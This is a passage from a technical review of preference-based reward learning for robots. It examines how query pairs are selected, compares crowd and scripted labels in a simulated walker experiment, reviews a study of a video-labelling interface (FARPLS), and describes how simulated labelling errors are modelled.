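Information gain depends on a formula that predicts how unsure the person will be, and that formula may be wrong. Later methods look for signs of an easy question in the behaviour itself.

S-EPOA has the robot practise without any reward before the questions begin. It learns a range of skills, which are distinct behaviours that the policy performs when given different values of an extra input. Another network predicts how much learned reward each skill will earn. The program then scores each pair as

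$$(1+\text{difference between the skills' predicted rewards})\times(1+\text{disagreement})$$

with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 2. A pair with a disagreement of 0.5 and a difference of 0.6 scores 2.4, so the labeller sees that one instead.

Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on simulated robot arms that opened a door, pressed a button and opened a window. A program compared pairs of segments and answered at random when the full runs they came from had earned similar total rewards. S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE and three other methods, including RIME, which is designed to tolerate wrong labels. The limit was 30,000 labels per task, which would take a person 25 to 42 hours at three to five seconds each.

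Better questions explain only part of this result. S-EPOA practised for at least 500,000 steps before the first question, while PEBBLE explored without rewards for 9,000. In the four-legged running task, the longer practice also improved results when the program chose pairs by disagreement. S-EPOA learned faster than the other methods even when the labeller made no errors, so it has benefits besides preventing wrong labels.

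SENIOR, the manipulation method by Ni and colleagues, selects pairs for visible motion. It first discards pairs in which the gripper mostly stays in one place, then picks those in which the main directions of movement differ most. As written, the direction score uses a statistical method that finds the line along which the gripper moves but not which way it travels, so two identical movements can count as opposites unless the program corrects for this.

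On six simulated tasks with doors, windows and handles, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised average success from 53 to 86 per cent. Adding it to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward model to improve the policy's value estimates, raised success from 54 to 97 per cent. A scripted labeller supplied 250 to 1,000 labels per task without errors, so easier pairs can't have made the labels more accurate. They may have shown more behaviour relevant to the task, and SENIOR also changes how the robot explores. Changing only the choice of pairs or only the exploration improved on MRN, but changing both worked best.

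Ni and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on a physical arm, 20 times per task. The SENIOR policy opened a door in 85 per cent of attempts and closed a box in 60 per cent. No other method exceeded 55 per cent on the door or 35 per cent on the box. The policies transferred to a real arm, but their training feedback still came from a program.

CLARIFY learns from the labeller which pairs of segments are clear enough to judge. It trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and represents each segment as a point in a space. Training moves two points apart if the labeller could choose between the segments, and closer together if the labeller skipped the pair. CLARIFY then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and uses disagreement to choose among them.

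Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a scripted labeller that skipped near-ties. Averaged over seven manipulation tasks with 1,000 labels each, CLARIFY succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 46 per cent for a baseline that chose pairs by disagreement and 87 per cent for training on the reference reward. They also counted the clear pairs each method chose in three of these tasks and a walking task. Choosing by disagreement did worst, as Proposition 1 would predict, with 13 to 32 per cent clear pairs, compared with 47 to 76 per cent for CLARIFY.

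The researchers also labelled the walking task themselves, giving 100 answers in each of three runs per method.

| Walking task, labelled by the researchers | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered rather than skipped | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the reference reward | 87% | 67% |
| Total reference reward of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

This is the most direct evidence that clearer pairs improve both human labels and the resulting policy, but it comes from three runs of one walking task with labellers who knew the task well.

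All these methods need clear pairs to choose from. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) creates more of them for a four-legged robot by training a new policy from scratch after each reward update and comparing behaviour from different policies. In the experiments, 60 per cent of the weight in each policy's reward is for behaviour that a network predicts people can judge against that of earlier policies. Each policy is therefore trained partly to be easy to judge, which may conflict with doing what people want.

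### What easy pairs fail to teach

Easy comparisons can show which behaviour is good without showing how a person trades one goal against another. Suppose a battery operator would pay up to 0.7 to avoid one discharge. The operator can easily choose a plan that costs 3 more and saves 50 discharges, but that choice only shows that they would pay more than 0.06 per discharge. If the plan saves only 5 discharges, choosing it raises this lower bound to 0.6, but the comparison is much closer to a tie. Finding the exact figure requires comparisons that the operator finds hard.

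Choosing only the clearest pairs can also make the questions repetitive. When Mu and colleagues did this with CLARIFY, the success rate fell from 78 to 61 per cent for turning a dial and from 68 to 49 per cent for sweeping an object into a target area. They suspect the pairs had become too similar to one another.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two aims separately and together on a simulated drawer-opening task. The success rate was 14 per cent with random pairs, 21 per cent with uncertain pairs, 70 per cent with clear pairs and 81 per cent when both criteria were combined. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between 70 and 81 could be due to chance. The labels came from a program imitating vision-language models, which are AI systems that interpret images and text. The program skipped or mislabelled pairs more often when the reward gap was small, and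 skipped pairs still used up the budget. The experiment therefore assumes that near-ties are hard to judge and penalises choosing them.

Another approach makes hard questions easier by telling people what to look for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare simulated movements of an arm carrying coffee. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance from a person, participants found the questions easier, and the reward learned from their answers was closer to the intended one. Some disliked having to ignore the other features. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, naming it helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

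Response times could supply some of the information that choices lack. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a choice reveals little about how strong a preference is, but people tend to answer faster when they feel strongly. Response times therefore help most with easy pairs and add little for near-ties.

It is also unclear how much the choice of pairs matters. When Adikari and colleagues picked the most uncertain pairs in their running-robot task, the gain over random pairs was modest, and the amount of behaviour in each question mattered more. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a small test with six people in a simulated maze. Random pairs did slightly better than pairs chosen by disagreement when 15 labels were chosen from each person's pool of 100, but slightly worse when all 600 labels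 were in one pool. The researchers attribute the difference to pool size, since a small pool offers fewer pairs to choose from.

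## A crowd experiment that set human labels against computed labels

In most of the tests so far, the labels came from a program or from the researchers themselves. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple collected labels from more than two thousand strangers and compared the policies trained on them with policies trained on computed labels. Their robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. The results may not carry over from locomotion to manipulation, where a labeller has to judge grips and contacts.

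### Earlier comparisons

Christiano and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of label in 2017. On simulated robots, human labels were generally between half as useful as computed labels and equally useful. They did clearly better with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which made the game easier to learn. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result came from a single run, while the computed-label results were averages of three or five runs, so luck may account for some of these differences.

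Before comparing the labels, the team also removed the penalty for large motor torques from the standard reference rewards. Nobody can see torque in a video, so if the penalty had stayed, labellers would have been marked wrong for missing it.

A follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), measured human mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent. Adding random mistakes at that rate to computed labels did little harm in most games but serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explained only part of the shortfall.

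### Fifty answers to every question

For each of the three tasks, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the crowd's labels, on computed labels and directly on the reference reward. Training lasted 500,000 steps. All ten rounds of feedback fell between steps 10,000 and 190,000, so the reward model received no new labels during the last 310,000 steps.

In each round, the program picked the 200 pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, and 50 people compared each pair. They could choose the first segment, the second, "equally good" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs whose majority answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 per round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model, and repeated the draw to get ten different training sets.

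In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. They gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total.

In the first round, the crowd and the scripted labeller judged the same 200 pairs. No policy had received any feedback yet, so these pairs could also be used for all three tasks. From the second round on, the policies had learned from different labels and behaved differently, so the crowd and the scripted labeller judged different pairs.

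### A good start and a poor finish

The table gives normalised returns, with the crowd's result first and the scripted labeller's second. The second row shows policies trained for 20,000 steps after a single round of labels.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels on which crowd and program matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Return after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
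| Average return up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average return after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, human labels produced better policies than computed labels in all three tasks. Averaged over the whole feedback period, the two kinds of label produced practically equal results. After the last round, the policies trained on computed labels were better, with the largest difference in the standing task.

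The crowd-trained policies didn't get worse. In walking they improved from 0.56 to 0.80, but the other policies improved more. In standing, unusually, the crowd-trained policies hardly improved once feedback stopped.

The early lead warrants some caution because Metcalf and colleagues report only averages for the first round, without the spread between runs, and the lead had disappeared from the average for the feedback period. The scores are also relative to a policy trained on the reference reward for the same number of steps. Running takes a long time to learn even with the reference reward, so a score of 1.01 after 30,000 steps probably means that neither policy could run yet.

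Running had the lowest match ratio and the smallest early difference in return. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from this that labels don't have to match for policies to perform alike. That may be right, but two policies that have barely started to learn would perform alike whether or not their labels matched.

### What a tie tells the reward model

The biggest difference between the two sets of first-round labels is that only the crowd recorded ties. The program's totals, made up of heights, angles and speeds, are almost never exactly equal.

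This makes the match ratio harder to interpret, because every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, even when a tie is a sensible answer. For example, if a fifth of the crowd's labels for running had been ties, a match ratio of 58 per cent would mean that the crowd and the program agreed on about 72.5 per cent of the pairs where the crowd chose.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels worked better at first because of the ties. Early in training, most segments show a robot flailing on the ground. Suppose one such segment has a total reward of 4.1 and another 4.0. The program stores (1, 0), the same label it would store if the first robot were standing and the second had fallen over. Training then widens the gap between the two scores, although the difference in reward hardly matters. If the reward model already scores the first segment one point higher, which gives it a 73 per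 cent chance of being chosen, a label of (1, 0) pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27. A tie pushes them back together with a strength of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. With only 100 labels to learn from and no ties among them, the reward model could waste much of its training on meaningless differences.

The same mechanism might explain why the crowd fell behind later. Once the robot can walk, only small differences in reward are left to learn, and a tie trains the reward model to ignore them. For walking and running, ties were about as common as clear preferences in the last round. But ties became steadily rarer for standing, where the crowd fell furthest behind.

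*RIME* (2024) describes a scripted labeller that imitates this part of human behaviour by recording a tie whenever two clips' totals differ by less than a set threshold. Metcalf and colleagues used only the version that always chooses a clip. Repeating the first round with the tie-recording version would have been an easy way to test the explanation. In some games, even the ordinary scripted labeller produces ties, because both clips often score zero. Christiano and colleagues thought such ties were still informative as long as they weren't too common.

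### Agreement rose while the policies fell behind

In the first round, the 50 labellers agreed little better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45. So the human labels were most useful, compared with computed ones, when the labellers disagreed most.

Arithmetic mostly explains the first half of this puzzle. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose the better segment of a pair and 40 per cent the worse one. Two people picked at random then agree 52 per cent of the time, and kappa is only (0.52 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04. Yet the majority of 50 such people picks the better segment about nine times in ten. A crowd can therefore produce good labels from answers that look close to random. In this example, a project with one labeller per pair would get labels that are right only 60 per cent of the time, so the strong first round is weak evidence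 about the quality of labels from a single person.

The second half is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide the policy well once its behaviour is close to the target, because the segments become too similar to judge. Other experiments have found that near-ties are hard to judge, and the rule that picked the pairs may favour them. But if that were the main problem, agreement should have fallen, and instead it rose. They also take this rise to suggest that choosing "becomes easier over the course of policy training", which contradicts their own explanation.

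Different patterns of agreement can produce the same average, though. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.45 could mean that in every pair 84 per cent of people favour the same segment, or that people answer unanimously on 45 per cent of pairs and at random on the rest. The scores for individual pairs suggest some mix of easy and hard pairs in walking and running, where about as many pairs had low agreement as high agreement by the eighth round. Hard pairs may therefore be part of the explanation for those two tasks.

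Near-target behaviour probably doesn't explain the gap between human and computed labels for standing. By the eighth round, most standing pairs had high agreement and ties had become rarer, and the match with computed labels rose slightly towards the end. The policies also weren't close to the target by the reference reward, as they collected only about three fifths of the possible return. If near-target behaviour were the problem, standing should have shown the smallest gap, but it showed the largest, with 0.61 for human labels against 0.96 for computed labels.

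When most of 50 people give the same answer, slips can't change the label. Any fault in the late standing labels must come from something the crowd shared, such as a viewing angle that hid a difference in height or a different idea of what counts as standing well.

It's also possible that the last round didn't cause the gap. The reward model trains on labels from all ten rounds, and the gap opened only after the labels stopped, when the policies reached behaviour nobody had judged. Christiano and colleagues had found that reward models without fresh labels capture only part of the goal, and that policies trained on them can behave bizarrely. The computed labels stopped at the same point, so the schedule alone can't explain the gap, but the crowd's labels may have produced a reward model that generalises less well to new behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues could have tested this by training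 a second reward model on computed labels for the crowd's pairs. They computed those labels for all ten rounds to measure the match ratio, but report comparing policies trained on the two sets of labels only for the first round.

They tested whether agreement can be used to pick out good labels by training policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random ones and on the 100 with the lowest.

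| Pairs used for training | Return, stand | Return, walk | Return, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most agreed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 least agreed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs beat the most agreed ones in standing and walking, and the difference in running was within one standard deviation. But the least agreed pairs did worst in all three tasks, so agreement carries some information about quality. Selecting the most agreed pairs seems to be the problem, as they are probably the most obvious ones and may also repeat one another. Selecting them probably also removes many of the ties. If ties made the crowd's first-round labels good, removing them should lower the return to about the level of computed labels. It did for standing (0.55 against 0.54), but for walking the return fell well below that level.

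All of this concerns the first round. The experiment does not show whether selecting by agreement would have helped in the last round, where agreement was much higher.

### The walk that was a run

The experiment calculates every return from the reference reward, which also produces the computed labels, so the comparison favours those labels. If the crowd had a different but reasonable idea of good walking, its labels would not match the computed ones, and policies trained on its labels would score lower, even if nobody made a mistake.

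For walking, this can be checked against the formula, which *Residual Reward Models* prints in full. Posture is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the height of the robot's torso with how upright it is. For a forward speed of $v$ metres per second, the reward at each step is

$$r=\text{posture}\times\frac{5\min(v,1)+1}{6}$$

Any speed above one metre per second earns the same reward as exactly one. The formula has no term for gait, and it never penalises running.

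The crowd used different criteria. Metcalf and colleagues reused the walking instructions that Christiano and colleagues had written for their contractors. The main criterion in those instructions is that the robot's centre should move to the right, and its height matters only if the two robots are roughly tied. The instructions don't mention gait either.

Suppose robot A moves at 2 metres per second with a posture score of 0.90, and robot B at 1.1 metres per second with a score of 0.95. Both exceed the formula's speed limit, so A earns 0.90 per step and B earns 0.95. The program picks B, but a person following the instructions picks A because it moves much further to the right. The mismatch counts as an error in the match ratio.

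Such pairs should become common only once the policy can exceed one metre per second. The match ratio for walking dropped in the last two rounds, which Metcalf and colleagues take as a sign that people were struggling. But it would have dropped in the same way if everyone had followed the instructions perfectly. They don't report the robots' speeds, so either explanation is possible.

The finished policy fits the second explanation fairly well. Metcalf and colleagues note that the "walk" people trained is a run, because both feet are off the ground in one of the pictures. The robot may even have learned the two gaits the wrong way round, since it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground at once in the "run". The reference reward doesn't distinguish a walk from a run, so none of this lowers the score for walking, and a policy with a return of 0.80 may never have walked.

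The objection is weaker for standing. The benchmark measures standing by torso height and uprightness, which is close to what most people mean by the word, so a difference of 0.35 is hard to explain by taste. People might have accepted a robot that stands with bent knees, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A simple test would be to show new people the trained policies, without saying which labels each was trained on, and ask which robot stands better.

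Mismatches can also arise because people look beyond the events in a segment. In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, each step has a reward of −1, so two segments of two steps each have the same total, −2. A scripted labeller marks them as a tie, but people would probably prefer the segment that leaves the machine in a better position for what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human preferences fit this forward-looking judgement better than they fit summed reward. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what a machine can do also change which behaviour they prefer.

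In some cases the human label is plainly right. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a pair of clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. The researchers who labelled the clips noticed which way the robot was heading, but the program did not account for the direction and gave the wrong label.

The same paper gives another reason to be cautious about blaming the labels. On four sets of recorded hopping and walking, a standard reward model trained on the researchers' labels led to an average score of 62, compared with 84 for the reference reward. With the same labels, a reward model that can give some moments more weight than others also reached 84. People seem to judge a clip by its striking moments, such as a fall, and a model that weights every step equally can't represent that. Metcalf and colleagues trained only equal-weight models, so part of their gap may come from the reward model.

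### Other tasks and robot arms

As of late 2026, no study appears to have repeated the full experiment on a robot arm, with a crowd labelling new behaviour throughout training. Several studies have made smaller comparisons of human and computed labels, and the two mostly gave closer results than in the walker experiment.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowd workers to label recorded behaviour from many benchmarks. On tasks where a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail, the algorithm that was most consistent overall produced policies that averaged 53 with computed labels and 49 with crowd labels. Almost all of the difference came from one set of hammering data. In three simulated driving scenarios, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for those trained on computed labels. The driving result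 is especially relevant to the objection above because it measures successful drives instead of reference reward. However, most of the advantage came from a left turn, and each figure averages only three runs.

Yuan and colleagues showed the crowd workers five examples with explanations and discarded labels from those who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. In a trial on the left turn, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. The labels therefore partly reflect the researchers' own standards.

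There is less evidence for robot arms. *MENTOR* (2024) found that human and computed labels differed on 10 to 20 per cent of pairs, and that a simulated arm learned to push an object about equally fast with either. The paper attributes the differences to human error, but the walker experiment casts doubt on that assumption. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used computed labels for most of its simulated tasks but human labels for a real arm, so these results don't compare the two directly. The arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts after training with five human labels, and opened a drawer in seven of ten after training with ten. But people supplied very little of the training data, because the method infers thousands more labels from similarities between videos. For one set of hopping data, the researchers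 switched to human labels because computed ones didn't work even in large numbers.

The crowd comparison by Yuan and colleagues could not have reproduced the late gap, because the policies trained on fixed recordings and nobody judged them as they improved.

*Residual Reward Models* collected labels during training from five volunteers who watched a simulated arm open a window. The screen showed each segment's total reference reward as a guide for doubtful cases. In the kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total. The reference rewards for arms also have faults. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the policy with the highest return on a door-opening task had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward.

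The walker crowd's final level of agreement, a kappa of 0.45, seems ordinary. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six people compared videos of two robot-arm policies without knowing which was which. Their kappa was 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring or turning objects over.

The experiment's most useful missing result is the crowd's match ratio at each size of reward gap. Mismatches concentrated in near-ties would look like errors of perception, while mismatches just as common at large gaps would point to a different standard. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), a study of image labelling, made this check with 20 people who chose the better of two outlines of an object. They matched the computed answer 97 per cent of the time when the gap was large and 84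 per cent when it was small. Metcalf and colleagues had the data to do the same for the walker, but report the match only by task and round.

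## A laboratory study of people comparing robot-arm videos

The experiments so far recorded which segment people chose, but few examined how people decided. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked people what they found difficult about comparing videos of a robot arm. They then built a labelling tool of the same name to address those difficulties and tested it against an ordinary interface.

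### What twelve people found difficult

The team interviewed 12 people aged 19 to 28, most of whom knew little about robotics or labelling. Each had just compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm picks up one of six cans and puts it in a bin. In the interviews, they watched a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking.

Many participants had trouble forming criteria. One first thought that the robot must never knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick it up again. Then he saw the robot push a can over and grab it, and changed his priorities. His earlier labels still followed the old rule, so a reward model would have to fit labels based on both rules. Unlike pressing the wrong key, such a change of mind biases all the early labels in the same direction. Other participants couldn't tell whether the gripper had taken a long path because they didn't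 know how long the paths usually were.

Participants also missed details. One overlooked a minor collision between the can and the table. Another said they couldn't judge power use without knowing which joints use the most.

The remaining difficulty was keeping participants' attention. The videos all showed the same simple task, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many pairs were left. Some also wanted to know whether their labels were any good and whether the robot was improving.

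### How the tool guides the labeller

Lyu and colleagues used the interviews and earlier research to compile 11 features that matter to labellers, such as collisions, speed and grasp position. FARPLS calculates these features from the simulator's data. For each video, it picks the feature whose value is furthest from the collection's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the average path is 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the average time is 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second. A run with a path of 1.3 metres and a time of 7 seconds is three standard deviations above average for path length but one for time, so the labeller sees a chart of path lengths. A red line marks this video's value and a blue line marks the other video's.

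The labeller can use buttons to jump to key frames, such as a collision, the can's highest point or the moment of release. The tool then repeats that moment from the camera angle that shows it best, in both videos if both contain it.

FARPLS also sets the order of the pairs. It groups similar runs and starts with pairs from groups the labeller hasn't seen, so that people learn the range of behaviour before they compare pairs that are hard to judge. Later, it takes into account how much other labellers disagreed about a pair as well. Some algorithms instead treat this disagreement as a modelling problem.

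To monitor attention, the tool repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 new pairs and then after every ten. If the labeller gives the same answer again, the tool shows a message praising their care. Otherwise, it shows one asking whether they are tired and suggesting a break.

### More consistent but slower

The experiment involved 42 other people, split at random into two groups of 21. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats, all from the same 30 videos. The ordinary interface included the repeats and a progress bar but none of the messages. Lyu and colleagues measured self-consistency as the share of the ten repeats that a person answered the same way as before.

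| Average per person | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, while those in effort and confidence were not.

FARPLS users repeated one more answer in ten than users of the ordinary interface, but took 39 per cent longer. A rough calculation suggests that the two interfaces yield nearly the same amount of information per minute. If people choose the wrong video by accident equally often on every pair, and ties are ignored, the consistency scores imply error rates of about 12 per cent with the ordinary interface and 6 per cent with FARPLS. By the entropy measure used for choosing questions, each label carries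 0.47 bits of information with the ordinary interface and 0.68 with FARPLS, or about 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute of labelling.

The improvement in consistency may also be partly due to how the repeated pairs were chosen. Both systems drew them at random from the pairs a person had already labelled, so early pairs had more chances to reappear. On average, about 3.5 of the ten repeats would come from the first 15 pairs, compared with 1.4 if every pair had the same chance. FARPLS showed pairs of very different videos early on, which probably made its repeats easier to judge.

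The charts in FARPLS could also make people more consistent without improving their judgement. Someone who always chose the video with the shorter path on the chart would give the same answer every time, even if path length hardly mattered. But labellers don't necessarily follow displayed numbers, as the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* showed. Because FARPLS changed the charts, key frames, order and messages at once, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

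### What people missed and what the video could not show

After the labelling, the researchers went through the 11 features with the 21 users of the ordinary interface and asked which they had noticed.

| Feature | People who overlooked it | Visible in the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | 18 | No |
| Contact force | 14 | No, only some of its effects |
| Orientation of the can relative to the gripper | 8 | Yes |
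| Speed, smoothness of speed, grasp position | 7 each | Yes |
| Path length, time | 6 each | Yes, but hard to measure by eye |
| Distance from the table and its edges, smoothness of path | 2 each | Yes |
| Collisions | 0 | Yes, though minor ones are easy to miss |

These counts show which features people remembered considering. The zero for collisions means that everyone had thought about them, though some people may have missed individual collisions. Seven people said they had noticed contact force, which they could only have inferred, perhaps from how the can moved.

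People can't correct for missing information by paying closer attention. *Ego2Contact* (2026), which trains a network to predict touch from video, notes that contact locations and forces are often ambiguous from vision alone. *R2S-Eval* (2026) instructs an AI judge of robot videos to assess force only from visible signs, such as wobbling, slipping and squeezing. A grip that is too hard but leaves no such sign looks the same as a gentle one, so training a policy on people's answers would not teach it to grip gently.

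The remedy is to measure the force and either show it to labellers or penalise it directly in the reward. FARPLS could get the force from the simulator, but a real arm needs touch sensors to measure it. FARPLS also estimates power use only by adding up the joints' rotations, so holding a heavy object motionless would appear to use no power.

Orientation, grasp position and smoothness are visible on the screen, so a better interface can help people notice them, for example by showing key frames. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a system for comparing robot policies, asked evaluators to explain their choices in writing and found that this made their labels more accurate. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of wheeled-robot drives in virtual reality and on a screen, both from above and from a bystander's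 viewpoint. They reported a clearer sense of space in virtual reality than in the bystander video. Virtual reality could therefore help people judge distances around a robot arm, but it wouldn't reveal contact force.

Every FARPLS video showed a successful run, so people were judging how well the robot did the task, which is much harder than judging whether it succeeded. In *PROVE* (2026), a second person agreed with the first about whether the robot had completed the task on 95.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated manipulation runs. Users of the ordinary FARPLS interface agreed with their own earlier answers only 79 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that high agreement about success is weak evidence that finer comparisons are reliable.

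### Were the labellers overconfident?

The two groups reported similar confidence, although one was less consistent. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the less consistent group may have been overconfident, and cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their performance.

The evidence for this is weak. The more consistent group was somewhat more confident, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups were equally confident. With 21 people per group and ratings this varied, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more. The average of 4.81 is also only slightly above the middle of the scale, and the scale doesn't define how consistent someone with that rating should be.

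Testing for the Dunning-Kruger effect would require checking whether the least consistent people overrated themselves most, but Lyu and colleagues report only group averages. Individual scores based on ten repeats would also be rough, since someone who is consistent 80 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people don't know what they have missed. When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, both groups gave neutral answers, averaging 4.00 with the ordinary interface and 3.90 with FARPLS. Yet many users of the ordinary interface said in interviews that they had missed important features. A general confidence rating is therefore unlikely to identify people whose labels are unreliable. Asking for confidence on each pair and repeating some pairs later would be a better test.

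### Fatigue and easier questions

Lyu and colleagues didn't measure fatigue directly. People took less time per pair as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity, but tired people may also answer faster because they look less carefully. Comparing people's consistency early and late in the session could help separate these explanations, but the paper gives only totals.

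*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of text labelling, used another measure, counting how often each of three people gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This check would be easy to apply to labels on robot videos.

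Fatigue can be a much greater obstacle for the people an assistive robot is meant to help. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to compare videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit. Each took roughly 44 seconds, nearly four times as long as with the ordinary FARPLS interface. Giving feedback in their own words took just over six minutes and felt less demanding, while a questionnaire took about four minutes. This test is somewhat unfair to pairwise labels, because an algorithm that selected which pairs to show would need fewer than 153 comparisons, but participants' workload would still depend on how long each one took.

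*Grana* (2026) compared ways of labelling progress in manipulation videos, with 12 annotators. Giving numerical scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76 per cent of the annotations were accepted. Marking where each subtask ended and where the robot performed poorly took 1.5 minutes, and 90 per cent were accepted. Annotators were apparently quicker and more reliable when marking events than when giving scores.

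Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, addressed users' wish to see the robot improve. People ranked ways for a real robot arm to hand them a marker, cup or spoon. The algorithm gradually offered movements closer to what they seemed to like, while keeping the options different enough to tell apart. Users found this algorithm easier and more intuitive than methods that did only one of these things.

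### From better labels to better robots

The FARPLS participants were mostly non-experts, with an average age of 23, and they judged a single simulated task. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model, so they couldn't test whether more consistent labels produce a better policy. More consistent labels may not help, since agreement rose in the walker experiment while the crowd-trained policies fell behind.

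Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies, although on a simulated hopping robot. Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes on each of two interfaces. One showed pairs of behaviours, and the other let them explore a map of behaviours and compare whole groups. The group interface produced 87 per cent more preferences, and 10.8 per cent of them contradicted the reference reward, compared with 12.8 per cent for the pairwise interface. Its policies earned 61 per cent more reward on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only ten people. Participants also found the group interface harder to use.

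In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let labellers compare pairs of videos of real robot arms on criteria the labellers named themselves. In a task with toast, one run might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which run is better overall, but easy to compare them on hygiene and then on handling. Labellers used 41 different names for criteria across 295 pairs. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, but there were about five labels per pair, so each pair took longer.

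This method also allows the criteria to change. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, labellers first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment. Because each label is stored with its criterion, later labels don't contradict earlier ones. The FARPLS participant who changed his mind about collisions would have benefited from this only if he had judged collisions separately from the start.

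Across four real tasks, policies trained this way outperformed the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Both the labels and the training method contributed to this lead. In a simulated task, the same kind of reward model led to 84 per cent success when the policy received a separate score for each criterion, but only 18 per cent when a different training method averaged the scores. With the first method, the same number of labels giving overall preferences led to 79 per cent success rather than 84, a difference within the margin of error.

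## Simulated labelling errors and the methods meant to withstand them

People who label robot videos miss details, change their criteria and get tired, but researchers can rarely collect enough human answers to compare algorithms. Most therefore add errors to a scripted labeller's answers and measure how much worse the trained policy becomes. Some algorithms still learn when 30 or 40 per cent of the labels are wrong at random. But when the errors depend on what the video segments show, a leading algorithm designed to withstand errors can do worse than one with no such protection.

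### Slips, ties, skipped questions and short memories

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues start with an error-free scripted labeller and change one rule at a time to measure the effect of each human weakness.

| Weakness | Rule |
|---|---|
| Slips | Give the opposite answer with a probability of 0.1 |
| Ties | Record a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Skipped questions | Skip the pair if both totals are below a threshold |
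| Short-sightedness | Give less weight to earlier steps |

For a segment of $H$ steps with rewards $r_1$ to $r_H$, the short-sighted program replaces the total with

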